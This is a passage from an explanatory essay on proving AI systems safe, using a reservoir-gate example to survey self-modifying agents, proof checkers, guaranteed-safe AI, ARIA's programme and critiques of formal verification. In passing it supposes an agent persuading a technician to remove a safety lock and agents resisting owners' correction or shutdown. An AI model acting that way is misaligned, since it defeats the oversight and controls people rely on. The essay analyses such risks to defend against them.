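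Another version of the agent makes one choice at a time. It knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule but not what they will be, as the Vingean principle requires. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either, but they need strong assumptions. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. At the reservoir, the agent could change the gate setting for one set of gauge readings, but not replace its whole program. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choices as well as if it already knew them. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

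Even with weaker assumptions, a theorem like this would cover only part of the problem. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to change might still change when it is indifferent, and a faulty patch from the contractor could change it whatever its motives. Tiling preserves bad properties as well as good ones. If the agent's goals undervalue the lives of people downstream, the owners will want to correct it, and it should let them. Demski and colleagues treat this as a question of whether the AI trusts the humans, meaning it doesn't want to interfere when they modify it or shut it down.

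### Can a tool tell whether safety will survive?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can determine in advance whether a safe system will stay safe when it modifies itself. The paper represents self-modification as an update rule that turns any program into its next version. A program keeps its status if it is safe both before and after the update, or unsafe both before and after. If the update depends only on a program's behaviour, then whether the program keeps its status is also a property of its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies again and no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. The proof assumes that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe, and that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe.

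From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even given that the current version is safe. This doesn't follow. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the update keeps the answer for one input but makes the program hang on all the others. Every updated program is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. In this example, no algorithm can determine whether the current version is safe, but the conclusion assumes that this is already known.

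The conclusion does hold for some other update rules. Suppose the old gate software is safe but also prints out a program *M*, and the update replaces it with software that runs *M* and opens all 30 gates if *M* ever stops. No tool can correctly decide for every *M* whether the new software is safe, because that would require solving the halting problem. The owners would be wise to refuse an update like this, and they can do so without solving that problem.

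Gumbau Mezquita also concludes more broadly that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. The lock is a counterexample. The agent behind it can learn new strategies forever, and the system's behaviour can keep changing, but the system will never open more than 20 gates. The theorem doesn't apply because no change behind the lock can make the system break the rule. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though this sacrifices some self-improvement. The loss is small for the 20-gate rule, since the agent gives up only changes to the lock and its wiring, but it could be much larger for a rule about everything that matters to the town.

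Another theorem states that for any checker that tests a system on a finite number of inputs, there is a series of versions that pass every test and are all unsafe. For example, if the tests cover water levels up to 12 metres, a version could behave perfectly up to that level and open every gate at 12.1 metres. When the owners extend the tests to 13 metres, the next version could fail at 13.1. This is a good reason not to rely on repeated testing, especially if the agent can find out what the tests are. But Gumbau Mezquita is wrong to claim that any checker that finishes must test a finite number of inputs. A checker can read the program instead of sampling its behaviour, and a short proof about a program can cover infinitely many inputs.

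### A chain of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita considers a tower of AIs, each supervising the one below it, which might check an advanced AI that people can't check themselves. A supervisor weaker than the AI it watches may miss violations, while one strong enough to see them all would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor. The AI at the top is therefore uncertified, however many levels the tower has.

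The proof assumes that every supervisor can modify itself in ways that might make it unsafe. That may be true of AI systems that judge one another's work, and adding another such judge wouldn't guarantee safety. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be a small program that never changes. It doesn't need to be as capable as the agent, because checking each step of a proof is much easier than finding the proof. People can verify this program once and put it at the top of the tower of supervisors. They still have to trust the hardware, the proof system and their own work, but these don't grow more complicated as the agent improves.

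### Accepting only changes that come with a proof

The owners could therefore require every change to come with a proof that the new version still obeys their rule. A fixed checker examines the proof, and the old version stays if there is no proof or the checker finds a mistake. The checker never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, so neither Rice's theorem nor Gumbau Mezquita's extension of it rules this out.

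Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a working system of this kind. It is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which a user's program can change the rules that the interpreter one level up uses to run it. Each change needs a computer-checked proof that everything that worked before will still give the same result. One accepted change gave a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so "(2 3 4)" now multiplies the numbers and gives 24. Ordinary addition still works, so "(+ 1 2)" still gives 3. The system rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no valid proof exists for it.

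Since every accepted change preserves the old results, any series of accepted changes does too. A person, a search program or a language model can write both the change and the proof, because only the checker has to be trustworthy. This small demonstration shows that a system can keep changing without losing a proven property, though preserving the meaning of old programs is far easier to define than being beneficial.

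The same reasoning works at the reservoir. The first version obeys the 20-gate rule, and every accepted change preserves it, so every later version obeys it. This argument assumes that whatever the checker's proof system proves is true. Because of Löb's theorem, the agent can't take this step itself, but the owners can because they can rely on assumptions outside that system. The agent only has to prove that each particular change preserves the rule.

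The obstacle returns if the agent wants to replace the checker with one that uses an equally strong or stronger proof system. In Amin's tower, the conditions for accepting a change can change, but only if the checker one level up approves. If the tower has finitely many levels, either the highest checker stays fixed or people have to change it. Amin lists the logic of such repeated self-trust as an open question.

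The rule also rejects some safe improvements. Without the lock, the owners couldn't install the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture until somebody proved the conjecture, even if no counterexample exists. A more ordinary example is a retrained neural network that predicts floods better but is too complicated for anyone to prove much about. The owners can still use the network behind the lock without a proof about it, but only if the lock can enforce the property they want to guarantee.

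Checking also takes time. Gumbau Mezquita warns that a new version may act before the checker has finished, and that a system that waits is unavailable until the check is done. The old version can keep running the reservoir while the checker works. The delay does little harm unless the update is an urgent repair, such as a fix for a fault that will open the wrong gates in tonight's storm.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

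Some computer scientists doubt that the Löbian obstacle will matter much. Program analysts regularly prove useful facts about software by choosing programs and methods that avoid the hard cases, even though the general problem is undecidable. People also predict their own behaviour fairly well without proving that their reasoning is sound.

A self-modifying agent could likewise choose changes that are easy to analyse. For example, the reservoir agent could divide the water level into ten bands. It would draw an arrow from one band to another if, in some storm the owners allow for, the new software might move the water from some level in the first band into the second within an hour. There are at most 100 arrows, so a computer can easily check for a path from the present band to an overflow. Extra arrows may cause the agent to reject safe software, but as long as it includes every required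 arrow, it will never approve software that lets the reservoir overflow in those storms.

Researchers who defend the work on tiling agents agree that undecidability needn't prevent such proofs, but they worry about programs that build other programs. The millionth program in such a chain may rely on principles that nobody understood when the first one started, so the designers can't draw its bands and arrows in advance. They would like to argue that it is safe because each version builds only safe successors. Each version would need to make the same argument about the next, which requires it to trust reasoning like its own, and Löb's theorem applies to that kind of trust.

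They also doubt that ordinary reasoning is reliable enough for so many changes. If an agent makes a billion changes to itself, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, about a thousand will corrupt them. People predict their own behavior well enough to plan a week, but nobody has tested that ability across a billion changes to their own mind. Critics can reply that formal proof isn't the only possible source of high confidence, and that nobody has shown a realistic AI design failing because of Löb's theorem.

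The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much the agent may change without outside help. If people keep a fixed checker and a property they can state precisely, the obstacle limits them very little. It matters more when the agent has to redesign everything, including how it judges its own designs, and no one outside can check the result.

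## Proving safety relative to a model of the world

A fixed checker can confirm that every new version of the agent obeys the 20-gate rule, because the rule doesn't depend on the river. But the town wants a guarantee that it won't flood, and a proof of that has to start from a description of how water enters and leaves the reservoir.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most developed plan for such proofs. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification in the model. In its simplest form, if *W* is the set of world models that the designers take seriously, the verifier has to show that

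*for every model w in W, the probability that policy p violates the specification is at most δ*

where *δ* is the risk people have decided to accept, possibly zero. Dalrymple and colleagues add that society should choose this risk, ideally by collective deliberation. They also want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate the danger where it can't be exact. The result is a conditional guarantee, but a demanding one.

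Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that tests alone can justify high confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that rate may rise if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory, although engineers also learned a lot from the bridges that fell.

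### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 in one column isn't equivalent to level 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
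| 2 | A learned causal model, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
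| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A random search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
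| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The lock that enforces the 20-gate rule reaches the top level for both the world model and the verifier, because it works in any world and has a short proof. It still permits floods, so a high level indicates how far to trust a guarantee but not how useful the guarantee is.

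Specifications are hardest to write for general systems. To require that a chatbot never give harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model everything the advice might lead to. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may track harm well in normal use but fail once a capable system looks for ways around it. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to do more once it has met them. One example is "the reservoir never overflows." A system told to "make the risk of overflow as small as possible" could always try to reduce the risk further.

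For strong guarantees, they want a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 9, the verifier produces a formal proof. People don't need to be able to read the proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check it and they can read that code instead.

### A guarantee for the reservoir

The reservoir's owners can build a guarantee of this kind without forecasting any storm. Let *E* be the empty space in the reservoir in cubic metres, *q* the average inflow during the next hour in cubic metres a second, and *g* the number of open gates. If each gate releases 5 cubic metres a second, then an hour later

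*new E = E − 3,600 × (q − 5g)*

This is conservation of water. The rest of the world model is a set of cautious limits on the inflow. During a storm, *q* can be anything from 0 to 300, and between storms it is at most 20. A storm lasts at most 12 hours, and at least 48 hours pass before the next one.

The specification requires that *E* never fall below zero and that the dam never release more than 100 cubic metres a second, the most the river below can safely carry. The release limit means the agent can open at most 20 gates. The owners add one rule, which a filter can enforce. Whenever an hour begins with less than 9.1 million cubic metres of empty space, exactly 20 gates must be open. Otherwise the agent may open any number up to 20.

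The proof that this works starts with the dry hours. At most 72,000 cubic metres can flow in during a dry hour, so an hour that begins with at least 9.1 million cubic metres of empty space ends with at least 9.028 million. If the hour begins with less, 20 gates are open and the empty space grows by at least 288,000 cubic metres. So once the empty space reaches 9.028 million cubic metres, it stays at least that large until a storm begins.

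In a storm, the space shrinks by at most 720,000 cubic metres an hour with 20 gates open, and by at most 1.08 million with all of them shut. If every hour of the storm begins with less than 9.1 million cubic metres of space, the gates are open throughout and the space shrinks by at most 8.64 million, which leaves at least 388,000. Otherwise, at least one hour begins with 9.1 million or more. The gates may be shut during the last such hour, but they are open for the rest of the storm, which is at most 11 more hours. From the start of that hour, the space shrinks by at most 1.08 + 11 × 0.72 = 9 million, which leaves at least 100,000.

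After the storm, the space recovers to 9.028 million cubic metres within 31 hours, well before the next storm can begin. So if the reservoir starts with enough space, it never overflows. The proof covers storms that come in bursts as well as steady ones, because it uses only the most water that can arrive in an hour. The reservoir also needs less empty space than the 13 million cubic metres that would hold a whole storm without releases, so the owners can keep nearly 4 million cubic metres more water for the summer.

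Dalrymple and colleagues allow developers to produce an AI, such as the agent behind the filter, by any method, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs are acceptable. They also recommend monitoring the model's assumptions while the system runs. In their design for a self-driving car, a backup system takes over when conditions leave the range the model covers, and it maintains a smaller set of core guarantees. If a gauge upstream showed an inflow of 310, the reservoir's backup might sound the sirens and protect the dam itself.

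### How accurate the model has to be

A model can also represent human behaviour as a range of possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing a set of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. At the reservoir, the model could let people walk onto the gravel bank at any time. But the set can become too large for any policy to be proved safe, for example if it includes someone breaking into the control room and opening all 30 gates by hand.

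Some critics think the world is too complex or chaotic to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If a proof covers *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, the specification holds with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. This is sound, but over long periods it requires a very accurate model. If *ε* is one in a million and each step is an hour, the formula guarantees only a 42% chance that the specification holds for a century.

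They also argue, less convincingly, that if AI becomes able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. An AI might be able to predict that one plan will work without being able to predict everything a safety proof has to cover, just as a burglar needs to find only one unlocked window while the owner has to check them all. People might also be unable to audit the AI's model.

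Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hydrologists can examine the figure of 300 cubic metres a second and object to it, which they can't do with an assumption hidden in a network's training data.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's case

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro drew the stronger conclusion that proof is the only path to AGI that people can be sure of controlling. An AI much cleverer than its designers might get around any defence that depends on their ingenuity, but no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. They expect AI to find most of the proofs, which people can check without trusting the AI.

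Dalrymple and colleagues explain that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof from physics that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Larger systems would combine these parts, and their proofs would rely on the proofs of the parts.

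Some of their early targets are modest, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in certain places or stop after a set time. These are mostly action guarantees, and they need no model of society. They are useful but limited, since a synthesiser that rejects every listed sequence may still make a dangerous unlisted variant.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest extracting the algorithm a neural network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code and verifying that code. In 2024, Tegmark, Eric Michaud and others tried the extraction step on small networks trained for 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and recovered a working program for 32. Nobody has done this for a large language model, whose knowledge may not fit into a program short enough to analyse.

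An AI can't outwit a theorem, but it can try to make the theorem's assumptions false. If the proof assumes that nobody replaces the lock on the gates, a clever agent could persuade a technician to replace it. An AI could also be safe without a proof, though a proof may be the only way for people to be certain that it is. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, doubts that proof can provide that certainty for the physical world.

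### What the completeness theorem provides

Omohundro has also appealed to a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1929, before the better-known incompleteness theorem. The completeness theorem appears to promise that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists. It concerns first-order logic and says:

*If a statement is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, then it has a finite proof from those axioms.*

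A proof from the owners' axioms must hold in every structure that satisfies them, and the real river is at most one of those structures. Suppose the river's inflow never exceeds 300 cubic metres a second, but the axioms require only that it not be negative. The reservoir will never overflow, yet the owners can't prove this, because a river with an inflow of 5,000 also satisfies the axioms. If they add the 300 limit as an axiom, they can prove it. But the proof doesn't show that the new axiom is true, and if it is false, the reservoir may overflow even though the proof is valid.

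The same gap appears in pure mathematics. The gate program opens all 30 gates if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true but the usual axioms of arithmetic can't prove it, the completeness theorem implies that some structure other than the ordinary numbers satisfies those axioms and contains a counterexample. That counterexample would be larger than every ordinary number, so no real computer would reach it. The program would be safe even though those axioms couldn't prove it. Such structures are also why Gödel's completeness and incompleteness theorems don't contradict each other.

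Considering only finite machines doesn't guarantee that a proof of safety exists whenever the agent is safe, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a completeness theorem for them. Even when a proof exists, the completeness theorem doesn't limit how long it can be.

The theorem is still useful when no proof exists, because it implies that some possible world satisfies all the owners' assumptions but has a flood. Finding that world shows them which assumption is missing. In the example above, it would have a river with an inflow of 5,000, and the owners would know to ask the hydrologists for an upper limit on inflow.

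### The programme in practice

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds high-risk research. Its founder, Dalrymple (2023), conceded in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible. Dalrymple hoped instead to use general AI to write specifications for ambitious tasks, and then to find solutions that people can certify.

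The original plan also had a political aim. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the plan was to show that advanced AI could be economically valuable under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

ARIA changed this plan because of progress in AI. In late 2025 it cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. The programme's leadership said in a published interview (ARIA, 2025) that general models would probably soon have most of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside into tools for modelling and proof, dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped high-risk AI might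 not become openly available, but that this hope proved wrong. A gatekeeper has no effect on people who can run a powerful model without it, so even a perfect guarantee for one system may do little to make the world safer.

The results so far are mostly models and tools. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now testing AI systems with industrial partners. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use, from code on Android devices to systems that contain AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's note on Dalrymple's 2023 document, the agency reorganised its portfolio in August 2026 and moved this work into an area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", without affecting any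 active funding.

The main research on world models in the 2026 programme is an attempt to design a common language for them. A model of the reservoir has to combine software that acts in hourly steps, water that flows continuously, random weather and perhaps a neural network. Engineers describe each of these in a different mathematical language. Ammann wants a single foundation that can combine these languages and handle both known probabilities and ranges without probabilities. Ammann lists water operations among the possible uses.

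Researchers in the programme also hope to use certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. The reservoir proof contains a simple one, the shortfall, which is the amount by which the empty space is below 9.028 million cubic metres. The shortfall is at most 8.928 million after a storm and drops by at least 288,000 every dry hour until it reaches zero, so we know without simulating the recovery that it takes at most 31 hours. For a complicated system, a neural network can learn a suitable function, and a checker can confirm that it always decreases as required.

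Other researchers see proof as one method among several. The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that an international group of AI scientists agreed on in 2025, recommends several layers of defence, so that the failure of one need not be a disaster. It covers building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release.

### The price of a proof

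For a long time, the main practical objection to formal proof was how much work it took. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel, the core program that keeps other programs apart. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler.

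The effort on seL4 improved security in practice. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, systems built on seL4, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, withstood sustained attacks by experts. The work also continued for years. Proofcraft (2026), which maintains the proofs, announced only in August 2026 that it had completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. These proofs still depend on a published list of assumptions.

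AI has made proofs much faster to write. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann argued that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models, because a proof checker rejects their mistakes and they can try again. Less than a year later, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that this took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Claude averaged almost 50,000 lines an hour, while the people who verified seL4 averaged about 10,000 lines a year each, although their proofs were probably much more concise.

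In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

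According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs built from these libraries exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, the project started with tests at level 4 or 5 and ended with proofs at level 9.

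The proofs cover only particular entry points to each library, not everything a program might do with it. They also assume a model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a processor design that few phones or servers use. Most importantly, a program can run without crashes or memory errors and still give wrong answers, so gate software with such a proof could still open the wrong gates.

The proofs are also very long. The total in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) works out to about 750,000 lines per test program, nearly four times the length of the original seL4 proof. Nobody will read them, so people have to trust the checker and the statements it checked.

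Other projects soon covered more common processors and richer properties. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most laptops and servers. The proof is about the compiled program rather than its source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026, *AlphaProof Code*) proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app, including that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Their AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof. But the proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*).

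### Neural networks

All these proofs are about programs that people or AI wrote as code. A neural network is harder to verify because its behaviour comes from many learned numbers whose structure no programmer designed.

A tiny example shows how verification works. Suppose a network reads a water level *x*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and calculates

*y = max(x − 0.5, 0) + max(0.5 − x, 0)*

The owners want to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.6. Each of the two terms is at most 0.5, so a quick bound gives *y* ≤ 1, which is too loose to prove this. The left term is zero when *x* is below 0.5, and the right term is zero when *x* is above 0.5. Checking the two cases separately shows that *y* ≤ 0.5 in each, which proves the property.

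This method, called branch and bound, calculates rough limits and divides the problem into cases wherever those limits are too rough. Each unit of the network can double the number of cases, so 30 units may produce a billion. Good tools avoid checking most of these cases, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete for networks built from this max function.

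The size of network that a tool can handle therefore depends on the property being checked. Katz and colleagues studied networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. They could prove statements about whole regions of possible situations, such as how the network rates an option whenever another aircraft is far away and much slower. By 2023, according to Dalrymple, formal methods were reaching networks with more than 100 million parameters (the learned numbers). One of the largest networks in the field's annual competition was an image classifier of about that size, but the property checked was only whether tiny changes to a particular picture could change its label. That check doesn't establish whether the label is right or how the network handles other pictures.

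Some language models have more than a trillion parameters, about ten thousand times as many. Besides their size, another difficulty is that nobody has a formal statement of "gives no harmful advice" for a tool to prove. A reservoir network with 12 gauges is much closer to the aircraft case. The reservoir's owners might be able to prove that the network opens at least ten gates whenever the water is above the amber mark. If they can't, they can still use the filter.

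### What becomes easier

If AI agents can repair a proof overnight, every version of the system can have its own proof, which largely answers Jilk's objection that proofs can't keep up with frequent patches. When proofs take little work, the owners can also verify the control program and the operating system, which earlier projects often had to assume were correct, and they have less reason to reject a good design just because its proof would be long.

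Rice's theorem still applies when safety is proved relative to a model, so an agent may search for a proof for weeks without discovering whether one exists. Computation also remains a limit when a network or a set of possible storms has too many cases to combine.

The harder work is now deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, find in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. At Signal, the 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines describing the processor and the desired properties, which people have to trust. A proof checker can't find mistakes in those descriptions. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and mistakes of this kind are one reason.

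Letting an AI write the model as well as the proof makes such mistakes easier to miss. Suppose an agent models the reservoir's contents as a number that can never exceed the reservoir's capacity. It can then prove in one line that the reservoir never overflows, whatever the gates do, and the checker will accept the proof because it follows from the model. The owners could catch the error by asking the agent to prove the same thing with every gate permanently shut. If that proof also succeeds, the model is wrong.

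Tests like this can expose a model that makes safety too easy to prove, but they can't confirm the figure of 300 cubic metres a second. To confirm it, the owners need rainfall records, flood marks on old buildings and a hydrologist's judgement about storms nobody has yet seen. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make this evidence easier to get.

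## Adding up the risk that a proof leaves

If the river can bring in 400 cubic metres a second instead of the 300 assumed in the proof, the reservoir can overflow even though the proof is correct. The owners therefore still need to know how much risk remains after the proof is done.

Luke Muehlhauser argued in a 2013 essay for MIRI, which he ran at the time, that proofs raise confidence in a system but never bring it to 100%. His main example is Michael Rabin's 1979 proof that an efficient method for breaking Rabin's encryption system would also factor large numbers into primes efficiently. Cryptographers call such systems "provably secure", but nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a proof of that would also settle P versus NP.

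An attacker may also do something that the proof doesn't consider. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that Rabin's system is much easier to break if the attacker can trick its user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Other attackers work out secrets from the electricity that a computer uses. And some proofs are wrong. In 2007 a team published a "provably secure" type of digital signature whose four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed, and two years later other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break.

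MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably friendly" because people took it to mean a 100% guarantee. Muehlhauser thought that when Yudkowsky talked about proof, he meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, such as the way it modifies itself, and not about its behaviour in the physical world. In 2005 Yudkowsky described a big advantage of such proofs. If the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, so the risk doesn't build up from step to step. Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's message as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely won't. His essay doesn't argue for the second claim, and people rely on plenty of unproved systems.

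### The sum

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm over the next century is at most *δ*. Let *s*, *w* and *e* be the chances that the specification, the world model and the proof itself are wrong. If all three are right, the chance of harm is at most *δ*. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most *s* + *w* + *e*, whether or not the mistakes are connected. So

*total risk ≤ δ + s + w + e*

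If *δ* is one in a billion and the other three are 1% each, the total can still be about 3%. Improving the proved bound to one in a trillion would leave the total at about 3%. If a hydrologist halved the doubt about the river, the total would fall to about 2.5%.

This is an upper limit, since a mistake might not cause a flood. If each mistake has a one-in-ten chance of causing one, the total is about 0.3%. That discount may be reasonable for a river, but it is much less reasonable for an attacker or a capable agent that looks for errors in the owners' model.

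The 1% figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes about how often mathematicians get proofs wrong. Ralph Boas, who edited the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers and could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. A theorem can therefore be true even if its proof is wrong, which makes *e* less worrying than it looks. This may not hold for AI, because mathematicians seem to have a good sense of which theorems are true, but nobody has a comparable sense of whether a million lines of code are safe.

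A computer that checks every step makes *e* much smaller, but it doesn't reduce *w*, because it can't check whether the proof's assumptions are true of the world. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb, once did a similarly limited check of a colleague's calculation of the chance that a test would ignite the whole atmosphere. The arithmetic seemed correct to Hamming, but he didn't know whether the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen were right, because nobody could have done experiments at those energies. The colleague replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

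Users can also misjudge how much of a product a proof covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes five new vulnerabilities in CE Labs cryptographic libraries that contain verified code. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself. Even if CE Labs is right, anyone who installs the libraries gets the unverified parts too.

### Dickson's objections

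Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification will not produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future, because proofs are about symbols and the threats are in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail from its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would still leave a failure rate of roughly 40%.

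Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) accepts that a proof is about a model but denies that the model has to be exact. The statement "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true without giving the temperature. A model can also be useful when it leaves out a lot of detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation where the soft rubber hitting the ball was the hardest thing to reproduce, and an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the game. Ammann concedes that nobody has certified how large the approximation's error can be. A misjudged shot only loses a point, so the robot is weak evidence that a similar approximation would be good enough for a dam.

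Omohundro gives the example of bridges, which engineers build by explicit rules and which rarely fall down. AI could turn those rules into formal statements and prove that each new design follows them. Another participant in the discussion objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A person or an AI that wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still succeed. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and wants proofs that hold against a stated class of attackers, which someone would first have to describe correctly.

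Dickson also read the advocates as promising a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe called this unfair, because Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for a bound on the probability of failure. Dickson answered that Tegmark and Omohundro hardly mention probability, and that only a bound close to zero is interesting when an enemy is looking for weak points. The bound has to be smaller when the harm is worse. Nobody should accept a 1% chance that a machine will make a dangerous pathogen, even though many towns would accept the same chance of a flood in a century.

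Dickson also predicts that any guarantees will cover only short periods. For a reservoir, that may be enough. Ammann describes a design in which a clever controller runs the system and a simple, cautious one stands by. Before each step, a checker confirms only that the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. The reservoir's checker would confirm every hour that, however much water arrives in the next hour, opening 20 gates would still prevent an overflow. If it couldn't confirm this, it would open the 20 gates at once. Each check covers only a short period, but together they protect the reservoir for as long as the checks continue and the limits on inflow are right.

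### Threats too complicated to model

Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesisers are Dickson's main example of a threat that nobody can model. To predict whether a given sequence could hurt anyone, a verifier would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for testing software, made the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), calling the proposal a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

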